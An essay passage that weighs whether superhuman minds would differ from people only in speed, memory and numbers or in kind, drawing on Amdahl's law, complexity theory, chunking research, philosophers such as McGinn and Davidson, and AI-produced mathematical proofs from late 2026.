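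Language models provide some evidence about what extra thinking does for a fixed mind. Researchers use the term test-time compute for the computing power a model spends on answering a question rather than on training. OpenAI trained its o1 model, released in September 2024, to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. On a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, o1 averaged 74 per cent with one attempt per problem, and scored 83 per cent when the researchers took the most common answer from 64 attempts. Bradley Brown and colleagues reported in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) that a model fixed 15.9 per cent of a set of real software bugs with one attempt each and 56 per cent with 250 attempts. They ran tests on the code to see which attempts had worked. On problems without such a check, they had to choose among the answers by voting or with a scoring model, and the benefit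 levelled off after a few hundred attempts.

The model was the same throughout, and more attempts had turned a small chance of success into a large one, though someone who saw only the scores might think it had gained a new ability. Speed also helps a mind much more if it can recognize a good answer. A mind that had a brilliant idea once in a million tries but could not tell it from the other 999,999 would gain almost nothing from running faster.

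### Deadlines and waiting

Speed can produce something very like a new ability when a task has a deadline. A perfect forecast of tomorrow's weather is useless if it takes a week to compute. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) collects examples of this threshold effect. Japan's earthquake warning system can stop trains before the shaking reaches them only because it detects the earthquake and sends the warning faster than the wave travels. Route planning became useful once it took about a minute, which 1990s technology could manage. Driving requires decisions within seconds, and Sandberg dates computers' ability to drive in natural surroundings to 2006. The change from being unable to drive to being able to was fairly sharp, and more speed has since improved the quality of driving.

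By the test for a change of kind, these systems gained nothing new, since a slower computer could have worked out the same steering commands, though too late to help the passengers. This is a good reason to think that a difference in speed alone could have radical consequences. A weakly superhuman mind could negotiate, trade or fight in situations where people would not have time to form a thought.

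The philosopher Max More objected in the 1998 debate that the rest of the world would slow down a superfast human intelligence, which would still have to run experiments, wait for the results and get slower people to cooperate. It would also keep a human's limited imagination and difficulty with long chains of reasoning. He thought that a handful of these minds would make little difference, and that millions working together would bring impressively quick progress but no sharp break.

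A rule from computer engineering puts a number on the waiting. Suppose a ten-year research project consists of nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for cells to grow. If the researcher thinks ten times faster, the project takes 1.9 years. At a hundred times the speed it takes just under 1.1 years, and at a million times the speed, a year and about five minutes. Since 10 per cent of the work cannot go any faster, the total gain can never exceed tenfold. The general formula, which engineers call Amdahl's law after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, is:

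speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the improvement speeds up (0.9 in the example), and s is how many times faster that share becomes. If only 1 per cent of the time were spent waiting, the maximum speedup would be a hundredfold.

Communication also causes delays. Sandberg notes that signals in optical fibre travel at about 70 per cent of the speed of light. A message from London to New York and back therefore takes at least 0.05 seconds, which a million-fold mind would experience as about 15 hours, even if its correspondent replied instantly. Very fast computation therefore favors small systems whose parts are close together.

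An estimate from Amdahl's law is only as good as its value of p, and a clever researcher can change p. In the example, the researcher might run all the cell cultures at once, find a faster-growing cell or realize that an old experiment already contains the answer. The law also assumes that the project stays the same size, but a mind that must wait a year could spend it doing a million years of thinking about the same problem in greater depth. The value of that extra thinking depends on how much the mind can still learn from the existing data. In mathematics it might be extremely valuable, because mathematicians rarely have to wait for physical processes. In medicine, some questions about a drug's effects over ten years may take about ten years to answer.

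History does not show a simple link between processor speed and progress. In a debate with Hal Finney and others, Hanson pointed out that progress had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had since become vastly faster without much effect on the rate of progress. Finney replied that the world might not yet have enough computing power to make a difference.

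In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), the economist Charles Jones makes an argument similar to Hanson's. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. The computer does routine calculations extremely fast, but somebody still has to decide which ones are worth doing. Jones calls slow steps like this weak links. In his model, even unlimited software would make the United States only about 2 per cent richer, because software is about 2 per cent of its economy.

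Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post, objects that Jones assumes production needs a fixed set of tasks. Bayesian Investor expects annual growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario. Fixing the list of tasks is a serious limitation when the machine is sapient, since people often deal with a slow step by finding a way to work without it. Photographers, for example, once had to wait for a laboratory to develop their film, but digital cameras removed that step.

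Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, leans towards More's view. *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of his 2024 essay, quotes a footnote in which he predicts that AI will keep getting smarter but that factors other than intelligence will eventually limit its effect. One participant asks how anybody could be confident that far more intellectual work than civilization has ever spent on any topic would find no way to speed up or get round these bottlenecks. The question is fair, but it doesn't show that every bottleneck can be overcome. Whether one can be probably depends on the bottleneck, and general arguments about intelligence are unlikely to settle it.

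### Memory

Multiplying 47 by 86 in your head means remembering 3,760 (47 times 80) while you work out 282 (47 times 6), then adding them to get 4,042. Most people can do this with some effort. Very few can multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads, although anyone who knows the method can do it on paper. The limit is working memory, the small number of things a person can keep in mind and use at once. The psychologist George Miller suggested in 1956 that it holds about seven items, and later researchers have put the number closer to four.

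But a single item can contain a great deal. The digits 1 7 8 9 1 0 6 6 1 9 4 5 are too many for most people to remember after one hearing, but someone who recognizes the dates of the French Revolution, the Battle of Hastings and the end of the Second World War has only three things to remember. Psychologists call this chunking. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about four. When the experimenters scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared. So the advantage came from seeing familiar groups where the beginner saw separate pieces, not from a larger working memory.

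Practice can greatly increase how much a person remembers by chunking. In a 1980 study, Chase, Anders Ericsson and Steve Faloon trained a student who could initially repeat about seven digits. After more than 230 hours of practice he could repeat 79, mostly by treating groups of digits as running times, since he was a keen runner. When tested on letters instead, he could repeat only about six. The training had given him better chunks for digits but had not increased the number of chunks he could hold in memory.

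In the 1998 debate, Damien Sullivan described how tools extend memory and help with other parts of thinking. An unaided mind has to come up with ideas, evaluate them and remember them. Paper takes over much of the remembering, which frees the mind for invention and criticism, and computers also take over much of the evaluation. Sullivan doubted that engineers could have designed the chips of 1998 without earlier chips, because keeping track of such a design might exceed a person's attention span even with plenty of paper. He still regarded the difference between human minds and much larger ones as one of quantity, like that between a computer with 4 kilobytes of memory and one with 16 megabytes.

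In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern is less impressed by what notes can do. An ant with "galaxies of notebooks" and billions of years might understand human civilization, but Gwern argues that the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than in the ant. Gwern also asks how the ant would come to use its notebooks well. This is a difficulty for treating paper as simply more memory, because notes help only a mind that can tell what to write down and when to look it up.

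A larger working memory could help because people notice a connection between two ideas only when both are in mind. A researcher with 1,000 note cards has 499,500 pairs to compare. At a minute per pair, that would take about 347 days without sleep. Comparing every set of three at the same rate would take about 316 years. A mind that could hold all the cards at once might see the connection immediately. This is only a difference in speed, unless some insights require considering twenty cards together. A person who can hold only four cards in mind could not reach those insights, even with unlimited time.

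Imagine a lamp with 20 switches that is on whenever an odd number of them are up. Somebody wants to find this rule from a long record of random switch settings and whether the lamp was on for each. Knowing the positions of any 19 switches gives no clue to whether the lamp is on, because the last switch can always reverse the result. A person who studied the record a few switches at a time would therefore find nothing. But the rule itself is easy to hold in mind. Someone who suspects that it has to do with odd and even numbers can check any line of the record by going through all 20 switches one at a time, remembering only whether the number up so far is odd or even.

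In this example, a large memory might help a great deal in discovering the rule, but notes are enough for testing and using it. To show that more memory would bring a change of kind, someone would have to find a truth whose explanation can't be shortened in this way. Evidence from differences between people doesn't settle whether such truths exist. People with larger working memories tend to do better on reasoning tests, which suggests that capacity matters. But training people on memory tasks has mostly made them better at those tasks, with little improvement in their reasoning.

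### Complexity

"Handling greater complexity" sounds like a matter of having a bigger machine, but how much a bigger machine helps depends on the problem. Computer scientists describe a method by how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, n. UBC's *Understanding Time Complexity*, a course page from the University of British Columbia, reproduces figures from a 1979 textbook for a computer that takes a microsecond per step:

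| Steps needed | n = 20 | n = 40 | n = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n³ | 0.008 seconds | 0.064 seconds | 0.216 seconds |
| 2ⁿ | 1 second | 12.7 days | 366 centuries |

If the computer becomes a thousand times faster, the largest problem the n³ method can solve in an hour becomes ten times larger, because 10³ is 1,000. For the 2ⁿ method, the size goes up by only about ten, however large the original problem was, because each extra unit doubles the work and ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. ChalmersGU Data Structure Courses' *Growth rates* gives the example of a 2ⁿ program that can handle size 1,000 in an hour and would reach only 1,003 on a machine ten times faster.

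A mind a million times faster could finish the 366-century problem in about 13 days, but a problem of size 80 would then take it some 380 centuries. Keith Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, concludes that any possible intelligence is surrounded by hard problems, as we are. He points out that complexity theory classifies problems rather than solvers, so it applies even to methods nobody has thought of yet. That is true of the results that have been proved, but much of the theory is conditional. Adams acknowledges that nobody has proved that problems such as finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities lack a fast general method, though most experts believe they do. His other main example, cryptography, rests on similar unproved assumptions.

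Gwern accepts the mathematics but disputes the steps from it to the conclusion that AI will be weak. In Gwern's reconstruction, the argument, which the writer Ramez Naam and others have made, is that most important tasks are computationally hard and that no one can solve hard problems unless they are small. The best mind would therefore solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals and gain only slightly more from them, and these small gains would have small effects in the long run.

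The claim that most important tasks are hard is based on the worst case, but the usual case is often easier. A proof of hardness typically applies to methods that must find the best answer in every possible case, which people seldom need. They can accept an answer that is nearly the best, use a method that is usually fast, or exploit what they know about the cases that come up in practice. For example, mathematicians have found the shortest tour through as many as 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest possible. People can also change the problem, for instance by putting barcodes on a warehouse floor to guide a robot that is bad at finding its way.

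Gwern also argues that small advantages can have large effects. In 2016 the best chess program had a rating of 3358, while Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was about 2882. The rating formula gives the program an expected score of 94 per cent against him. If we treat every game as a win or a loss, it would win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Chess becomes intractable for both people and computers on larger boards, but that does not remove the program's advantage on the ordinary board.

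*10 quick takes about AGI* goes too far in saying that complexity theory implies nothing practical about the limits of AI or people. lazygraduatestudent, an online commenter who studies complexity theory, accepts most of Gwern's caveats but points out that many problems really are hard in practice, and that the theory gives reasons why they should be. Predicting chaotic systems may be one such problem. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about twenty days. A superintelligence might be far better than people at almost everything and still be unable to predict whether it will rain in Oslo on a given day next year.

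None of these gains is a change of kind, because a slow machine with unlimited time can solve the same problems by the worse method. But a better method can help more than raw speed, as it does for the salesman planning a round trip. Sandberg's other example is the fast Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. The obvious method takes about n² steps, while the fast one takes about n times the logarithm of n. For a signal with a million points, the fast method needs roughly 50,000 times fewer steps, and Sandberg credits it with making online multimedia feasible. This gain came from a new idea rather than a larger computer. If later minds handle complexity much better than people do, it may be because they find such methods more often, which depends on how well they think as well as how fast.

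### Numbers and organization

A single mind can also get more done by becoming many. Bostrom uses the term collective superintelligence for a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance across many general domains "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system", in the words of EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*. Because the comparison is with current systems, a country that greatly improved its institutions might qualify even if none of its people were cleverer than those alive now.

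Chen (2023), in *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, quotes Bostrom's view that collectives excel when a problem splits easily into parts that different members can work on in parallel and check independently. Adding up a million numbers is an ideal case. One worker needs 999,999 additions, one after another. With enough workers, each pair of numbers can go to a different person, then each pair of results, and the group finishes in 20 rounds. Extra workers don't help with predicting the paths of three bodies that pull on one another, because each step depends on the one before.

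*Superintelligence 5* suggests that one fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group of slower ones. A person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. The fast mind can always do each group member's work in turn, and it loses no time in meetings. However, it may make the same mistake every time, whereas a group can include people with different knowledge and habits of thought.

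Sullivan argued in 1998 that people had already built superhuman collective minds. No one person fully understands a Boeing 747, yet a company can design one. Markets bring people together for projects beyond any individual's grasp, such as the effort to reach the Moon, and release them afterwards. Chief executives base their decisions on a superhuman amount of earlier thinking by others. On this view, the change Vinge predicted has been under way for centuries through language, money, writing and law. Sullivan expected direct links between brains to transform individual lives but add little to what organizations could already do.

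AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* accepts that they are only in a limited sense, and this caution seems right. A company can do far more than any of its employees, but the work on a Boeing 747, for example, is divided into pieces that individual engineers understand. Adding people helps much less when a task needs one very good idea rather than many ordinary ones. In 1999 more than 50,000 people voted on moves in an internet chess game against Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, and Kasparov won. Companies also react slowly. *Superintelligence 5* observes that when somebody steals chewing gum from a chain store, the company can respond no faster than the employee who is there, although it may have spent months designing the procedure the employee follows.

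A reader of AISafety.info's article replied that many human-level minds, organized the right way, might imitate a greater mind rather than just work in parallel. Universality makes this possible in principle, since enough people passing notes could run any program. But no company works like that. People in a company exchange conclusions they understand, which is a large part of why the company can correct its mistakes.

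The history of science offers some evidence about how much more minds would add to output. One participant in the *Superintelligence 5* discussion compared four lists of important advances with the number of scientists. He found that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. He concluded that total output hardly depended on the number of scientists, and blamed poor organization. But the way the lists were made may explain much of this result. If historians pick roughly the same number of great discoveries for each generation, discoveries per scientist will fall as the number of scientists grows.

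Another participant, who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, thought that the easy discoveries had already been made. The first experiments, which won a Nobel Prize, involved making a sheet and attaching a few wires to it. A few years later, a publishable result might require making a clean stack of graphene and boron nitride, attaching wires in exact positions, and then destroying the surface underneath. This participant also asked whether science would keep its present pace with only as many scientists as it had in the 1700s. That seems very unlikely, so the number of scientists must affect the pace, even if a thousand times as many scientists do not make a thousand times as many discoveries.

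The benefit of using a team of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks over many steps, also depends on the type of work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Yubin Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team that had the same tools and similar computing budgets. On financial analysis, where different agents could examine different parts of the question, a team with a central coordinator did about 81 per cent better than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did worse than one agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. The agents used part of their computing budget to tell one another what they were doing, which left less for working out the plan.

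## Strong superhumanity: whether some minds would be beyond human understanding

Vinge expected the most important later minds to differ from ours in something other than speed, because a dog that thought a million times faster would still think like a dog. He called such minds strongly superhuman. The further-change view requires that these minds be possible and that they have an advantage people could not overcome with more time, more memory or a patient teacher.

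### What a higher mind would have

Vinge admitted that it is hard to say what strong superhumanity would be like, but he suggested that such minds could communicate at many different rates, some far higher than ours. People exchange thoughts through speech and writing, which carry very little of what goes on in a head. Strongly superhuman minds might copy parts of themselves, merge to work on a hard problem and separate afterwards. In a short 1996 essay attached to his replies to critics, Vinge compared this with bacteria, which pass genes between very different types, and with companies, which can take over a failed rival's knowledge. He imagined a network of billions of nodes in which a huge mind might form for one task and then break up into smaller ones, perhaps of human size.

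Minds that could merge and divide, as Vinge imagines, would be very strange. If someone made a promise, then merged with two others and split into five, it is unclear who would have to keep it. Yet Vinge's description is easy to follow, so it is a poor example of something beyond our understanding. It covers how minds might join and divide but not what they could think, and a merged mind might have only thoughts that a person could also have.

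Bostrom's version, in *Superintelligence* (2014), is closer to what the further-change view requires. Besides minds that are merely faster or more numerous, he describes quality superintelligence. The online encyclopedia entry *Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, defines this as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent". The definition doesn't explain "qualitatively", but Bostrom's examples help. Some people of normal intelligence cannot recognize a tune despite good hearing, and others cannot recognize faces. They lack a particular ability that most people get from specialized brain circuits. Bostrom suggests that very useful abilities of this sort may exist that no human has ever had. He thinks a creature that gained one as valuable as language would be superintelligent, even if its brain were no larger or faster than ours.

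This is a fairly clear idea of what a second change of kind might be, but people often find a way around a missing ability. Someone who cannot recognize faces can learn to identify colleagues by their voices or the way they walk, which is slower and less reliable but usually gives the same answer. Bostrom also distinguishes what a mind can do directly from what it can do by first building a better mind, and allows that if people can build a superintelligence, they can indirectly do whatever it does. So on his account, a problem is beyond us if we can't solve it with our own minds. He has also written that advantages in architecture and learning methods may matter more than processing speed and memory, though they are harder to predict.

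A sceptic in a debate on Aaronson's blog compared "superintelligence" with "superpower". Anyone can define a superpower as an ability such as flight or X-ray vision, and would recognize Superman if they saw him, but the definition is no reason to think he could exist. Likewise, a definition of strong superhumanity is no reason to think it is possible without a further argument.

### The argument from animals

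The usual argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Animals cannot grasp much of what people grasp, however much time and teaching they get.
2. Nothing marks the human level as the last one.
3. So some minds could grasp things that people cannot, just as people grasp things that animals cannot.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Nobody has taught a dog what a prime number is, and a longer course would not help.

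In support of the second, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) that people picture intelligence on too short a scale, with a village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. On a longer scale that included mice and chimpanzees, the idiot and Einstein would be close together, with plenty of space beyond Einstein. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an online book, makes a similar comparison and argues that human ability is not "a natural plateau for intelligence". It attributes our level to accidents of biology, such as slow neurons and the size of skull that can fit through a birth canal. Because neurons are slow, the brain cannot quickly perform a computation that needs more than about a hundred steps in a row.

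All of this may be true without supporting the second premise. If people are universal explainers, as Deutsch thinks, evolution could have made them so by accident. *Plenty of Room Above Us* does mention two advantages that are better candidates for new abilities than size and speed: machines could follow better rules for forming beliefs, and could inspect and edit their own thinking. But people can also learn better rules once somebody has found them, as they did with statistics.

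Yudkowsky's line has no units, so we should ask why the mouse looks so far from the village idiot. An obvious answer is that the idiot can talk, count and give reasons, and the mouse can't do any of these. The distance would then be large because it contains a change of kind, which is the threshold view's claim. The space beyond Einstein might contain another such change, or only minds like Einstein's that are faster and better informed. The picture is a good reason to expect machines to pass quickly through the human range, since that range is narrow, but it isn't evidence of what they will be like afterwards.

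People may also be bad judges of where the top is. *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* is a story about Mr. Humman, a small-town chess player who divides his club into tiers. He puts himself in the top tier with Mr. Neumann, whom most of the town considers the better player. A weaker player often can't see what a stronger one is doing, so he may easily conclude that there isn't much to see. People came up with the threshold view, which also puts all sapient minds, including their own, in one top tier. That is a good reason to check its arguments carefully, but it doesn't show that the view is wrong, since Mr. Neumann would have been right to put himself in the top tier.

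### Goldfish and insects

Vinge had compared people facing superhuman minds to goldfish facing people. In his 1998 comments, Hanson rejected the idea that minds can be ranked on a single scale, with each creature unable to understand those far above it. Like Vinding, he thought a goldfish fails to understand people because it cannot think abstractly, and it cannot understand the general nature of another goldfish either. Hanson noted that theories of language, logic and computation all distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a very wide range of claims, and restricted ones. His example of a general system was the computers of the time, which were very stupid but could take in almost anything explained to them in enough detail. He accepted that future minds might be best understood through concepts nobody has yet, but saw little reason to think that nobody could explain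 them to us.

If Hanson is right, the failures of animals are little evidence about our own prospects, because they have a cause that does not apply to us. But a mind might be general enough to think abstractly and still not be general enough to understand everything. Computation theory has an example in a machine that reads a row of letters and has a fixed number of internal states, with a stack of cards as its only other memory. It can put a card on top or take the top one off, but it can't look at the cards underneath. This machine can check brackets nested to any depth, which it could not do without the stack. It can also check whether a row such as aaabbb has as many b's as a's, by adding a card for each a and removing one for each b. But this method can't check that aaabbbccc has equal numbers of all three letters, because the stack is empty by the time the machine reaches the c's,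 and mathematicians have proved that no other method using a single stack works either. With a second stack, the machine can do it, and can also compute anything else that any computer can.

This series therefore has two changes of kind before it reaches the ceiling. The difference between a goldfish and a person might be like the difference between having no stack and having one, which would leave a further step above us. In computing, we know that a person with enough paper is already at the ceiling. Nobody has a comparable theory of explanation, so we don't know how many steps there are in that case.

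*Incomprehensible Minds*, an email post from July 1998, makes a case much like Hanson's. It argues that the sciences of mind already let us imagine a "zoo of possible minds" and compare their strengths, which would be futile if minds like ours could never understand the most important concepts. According to the post, older researchers complain that each new generation reinvents the same concepts under new names. This may mean that the field has already found the main ones, but researchers would also keep reinventing the same concepts if human minds couldn't understand any others.

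In the debate of Finney and colleagues, Hal Finney asked whether insects, which probably understand nothing, have a built-in model of the world that successfully predicts human behavior at the level of detail it deals with. He thought it does fairly well. Butterflies avoid large animals, which is often the right thing to do because some people try to catch them. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have thrived around people for a very long time without any idea what people are doing. By analogy, we might predict some simple things about superhuman minds even if most of their thinking were beyond us.

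Bostrom made a similar point in 1998 with an invented superintelligence whose only aim is to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible. We could predict the benches without understanding how it made them. This helps with planning but does not settle the dispute about kinds, because a person who predicts the benches may still be unable to follow the mind's reasoning. The insects' success also took a huge number of generations, most of whose members died young, as natural selection fitted the butterfly's habits to a world with large animals. People could not expect so many tries with a superhuman mind.

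In his rejoinder, Vinge mostly stated what he expected rather than arguing for it. He wrote to the list on September 19 that the change would very likely be about as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, adding a goldfish as a joke. People had adapted to earlier technology because human minds are flexible, but he thought this change would be qualitatively greater. He was replying in part to Michael Lorrey, who had compared the singularity to a horizon that moves away as people approach it. Lorrey thought that people would keep improving themselves but would always regard themselves as ordinary humans and see the superhuman as still ahead.

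Vinge agreed that the change might look like this to someone who became more than human, and that such people "might take it in stride". He still disliked the word "horizon" because it suggests that someone remains the same person throughout the change. A four-cell embryo becomes a child by small steps, but it would be odd to say that the embryo has moved on to better things.

A change may seem ordinary to those who go through it, but that is weak evidence that it is only a change of degree. Nobody remembers first understanding a reason, for example. Suppose a woman enhances her mind a little every year for fifty years and ends up understanding something that no unenhanced person understands. Deutsch could say that she was a person throughout, so people can understand it. A supporter of the further-change view could say that she has become one of the minds they were predicting. They would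 agree about what happened to her but disagree about whether an unenhanced person could also have understood it, given enough time and help.

In his replies to critics, Vinge himself suggested a milder form of superhumanity, in which the self-aware part of the mind might be no deeper than a person. Much of our thinking is unconscious, and its results reach us as hunches. A superhuman mind might have a vastly larger unconscious beneath something like an ordinary decision-maker, and would seem like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. It could far outperform us yet be no better at explaining why its hunches were right.

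Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, was mostly satisfied by this. He found it hard to object to the claim that superhuman progress would be less understandable, and granted that other minds might think in radically different ways. He still objected to the timing. In his view, most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants might be very hard to imagine after another billion years, but Vinge expected the change within a few years of superhuman machines arriving.

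### Truths closed to human minds

Some philosophers argue, without appealing to any higher mind, that human understanding has limits. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn called a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot be extended to grasp it. The linguist Noam Chomsky gives the example of rats, which can learn many mazes, but not one in which they must turn right at every junction whose number is prime. The rule isn't mysterious, but rats have no way of forming the concept of a prime number.

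McGinn argued that humans cannot understand how the brain produces consciousness. He assumed that some natural property of the brain explains why we have experiences. Looking inward shows us the experiences but not the brain, and when we study the brain with our senses, we find only cells and chemicals in space. McGinn thought that we couldn't infer the property from these observations either, because we form theoretical concepts by extending what we can perceive, as when we think of molecules as very small objects. Inference would therefore only give us more facts of the same sort. He concluded that we cannot understand the property, though another type of mind might find it easy to understand.

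The weak step in McGinn's argument is about inference. Physicists have formed concepts that are not small versions of anything they can see. James Clerk Maxwell first modelled electromagnetism as a system of spinning cells with little wheels between them. A few years later he dropped this model but kept the equations, and physicists came to think of the field as something that exists in its own right. McGinn may still be right about consciousness, since it has no generally accepted explanation, but many problems have gone unsolved for centuries without being beyond human understanding.

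The astronomer Martin Rees makes the broader and more tentative claim that some aspects of reality may be as far beyond us as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees, and that a fuller understanding may have to wait for posthuman minds. In a 2017 essay, he explained why Deutsch's appeal to computation does not reassure him. The rule for the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly detailed pattern, takes up a few lines of code, and a modest computer can draw the pattern. But nobody who knew only the rule could picture the result the way they can picture a square. The earlier case of the person who carries out a chess program without knowing that it is a game shows the same gap between computing something and understanding it.

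Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry reply to McGinn in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) by distinguishing two kinds of limit on human understanding. People might be unable to represent a theory at all, in words, equations or anything else, or they might be able to state, test and use it without ever finding it intuitive. Quantum mechanics is an example of the second kind. Physicists can predict with great accuracy what an electron will do, though no one can form a satisfying mental picture of it. Vlerick and Boudry think McGinn's argument could at most establish a limit of the second kind.

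They also object to judging what people can understand by what an unaided brain can do. People extend their minds with instruments, mathematical notation and the work of others, and they use metaphors to get from familiar things to unfamiliar ones. Maxwell's wheels were such a metaphor. Someone who first pictures an electric current as water in a pipe can learn where the comparison fails and correct it, and may arrive at a concept they could not have reached in one step.

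This seems to me a good answer to arguments based on the fixed equipment of the human brain, but less convincing as a proof that nothing is out of reach. A metaphor has to start from something familiar, and there may be ideas that no series of corrections leads to. Gwern's ant also had tools, its galaxies of notebooks, but could not have used them well. People, however, have a long record of using such tools successfully, so the burden is on someone like McGinn to say where the series of corrections must stop.

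### Whether anyone could recognize such a mind

The philosopher Donald Davidson went further and questioned whether the idea of a completely incomprehensible mind makes sense. His *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) is about languages and ways of seeing the world, but the argument also applies to superhuman minds. To find out whether a stranger's noises are speech, we have to work out what would make each utterance true. We have to start by assuming that the stranger is right about most ordinary things, since we have no other way to match the noises with the world.

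Davidson illustrates this with sailing boats. A ketch and a yawl both have two masts, and differ in where the smaller one stands. If a ketch sails past and your companion admires the handsome yawl, he may have misjudged where the mast stands, or he may use the word "yawl" differently from you. You can decide which only because you agree with him about boats, masts and much else. If you found no agreement with somebody at all, you would have no reason to credit them with any beliefs, even mistaken or exotic ones. Davidson also thought that we cannot make sense of the idea of a language that is largely true but that we could never translate, because we understand truth in another language by translating that language into our own.

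If Davidson is right, we could never have grounds for calling something a mind unless we could make some sense of it. Otherwise we would see only a process, like the weather. Vinge himself raised this possibility when he wrote that people might take a superhuman creation for another force of nature.

Thomas Nagel replies in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) by imagining a world in which everyone permanently has the mind of a nine-year-old. One of them suspects that there are truths none of them could ever understand. In our world, adults could tell this person that the suspicion is correct. It would be just as correct in a world without adults, though nobody there could confirm it. I think this shows that our inability to recognize a truth or a thought is no proof that it doesn't exist.

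The further-change view also doesn't require superhuman minds to be completely incomprehensible. Someone who is hopeless at mathematics can chat with a mathematician about lunch and see that she is thinking, yet fail to follow her work. A superhuman mind could likewise agree with us about lunch and boats but do a lot of thinking that we could not understand. Davidson also argues against partial failures of translation, on the grounds that we can never clearly separate a difference in concepts from a difference in beliefs. Even if he is right, that does not guarantee that a person could learn everything a superhuman mind understands.

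David Roden responds in *Posthuman Life* (2014) by challenging the idea that our ways of interpreting one another set limits on possible minds. He points out that we do not fully grasp even our own experience. For instance, people can hear a tiny difference in pitch between two notes played together, but cannot tell which of the two they are hearing when one is played again later. If we cannot fully grasp our own minds, we cannot say in advance what every mind must be like.

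Roden also defines posthumans without referring to how they think. On his account, a posthuman is something that descends from people or their technology and has become able to live and act independently of human society. We could find out that a machine was making its own parts, getting its own energy and pursuing its own projects without being able to interpret its reasoning. Such a discovery would meet Davidson's demand for evidence fairly well, at least if the machine's behavior were complicated enough to look purposeful. But a posthuman in this sense need not be intelligent. A colony of simple self-repairing robots in a desert might qualify, and we could understand it completely. Roden has shown that Davidson cannot rule out radically alien minds by argument alone, but he does not claim to know that there will be any. He thinks we could find out only by making or meeting them.

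### The mathematics of late 2026

AI systems now do mathematics that the best human mathematicians had failed to do, so people can check whether they understand the results. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 such results. Its model had spent an average of about three hours on each of about 4,000 open problems. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category* that almost nobody appeared to have understood any of the proofs yet.

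One of them settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which Aaronson's wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on since about 2009. The conjecture concerns long lists of simple equations, each of which fixes the difference between two unknown numbers in clock arithmetic. Suppose some choice of the unknowns would satisfy 99 per cent of the equations. The conjecture says that finding a choice that satisfies even 1 per cent is as hard as a large class of problems for which no fast method is known. The model's proof used a new way of encoding information. Moshkovitz described it to Aaronson on the first evening as "some alien craziness", and she could not read the paper without help from an AI.

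About three weeks later, she was explaining the proof to other experts. She had studied it with several colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture, and with the model GPT-6 Astra. On November 4 she gave a three-hour public lecture to nearly 200 people. Aaronson (2026) reports in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* that she covered where earlier attempts had got stuck and how the new code avoids those problems, but not the final part of the analysis. A few days later, other experts were still writing clearer versions of the proof.

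A second case went more smoothly. In 2009, Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that if a simple enough formula takes many yes-or-no inputs and its value varies, at least one input must noticeably affect it. In November 2026, the company Physical Superintelligence announced a proof it had obtained with an internal Claude model. By the time Aaronson wrote about it, four computer scientists had produced a readable account. He had not yet understood the proof himself and said he was no longer an expert on his own conjecture.

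In a third case, people understood the machine's idea before the public saw it. A simple method for checking whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero takes about n² steps, and a conjecture about half a century old held that no method could do substantially better. The day before OpenAI's release, Virginia Williams and Josh Alman posted a method that takes about n^1.9992 steps. The saving is tiny, but it refutes the conjecture. According to Aaronson, a model from Anthropic supplied the crucial idea, and the company paid the two researchers to write and announce a digested version. They would have had to understand a good deal of the proof to turn it into a readable paper.

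These cases count against one quick argument for the further-change view. A proof can look alien at first and be explained in a public lecture within a month, so initial confusion is weak evidence that people will never understand an idea. The cases also fit Hanson's expectation that people could learn new concepts once somebody had found them.

They cannot show that nothing is beyond us, though, partly because people chose the problems. If there are questions that people are unable to ask, OpenAI's list did not include them. Vinge once suggested that after the singularity, any goal might be attainable if humans could state it and measure success objectively. Open mathematical problems are goals of this kind.

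Proofs are also unusually well suited to human readers, because they must break down into steps that follow from earlier ones by rules people wrote. A very long proof may be impossible to survey as a whole, but its individual steps are easy. If a machine had a concept that could not be broken down this way, it might use that concept to find a proof and then leave the concept out of the write-up. Mathematicians who checked the proof would understand everything on the page and still not know how anyone could have thought of it. This happens between people too, and it rarely means that the author has a different kind of mind. But it does mean that following a result is weaker evidence of understanding than being able to produce the next one.

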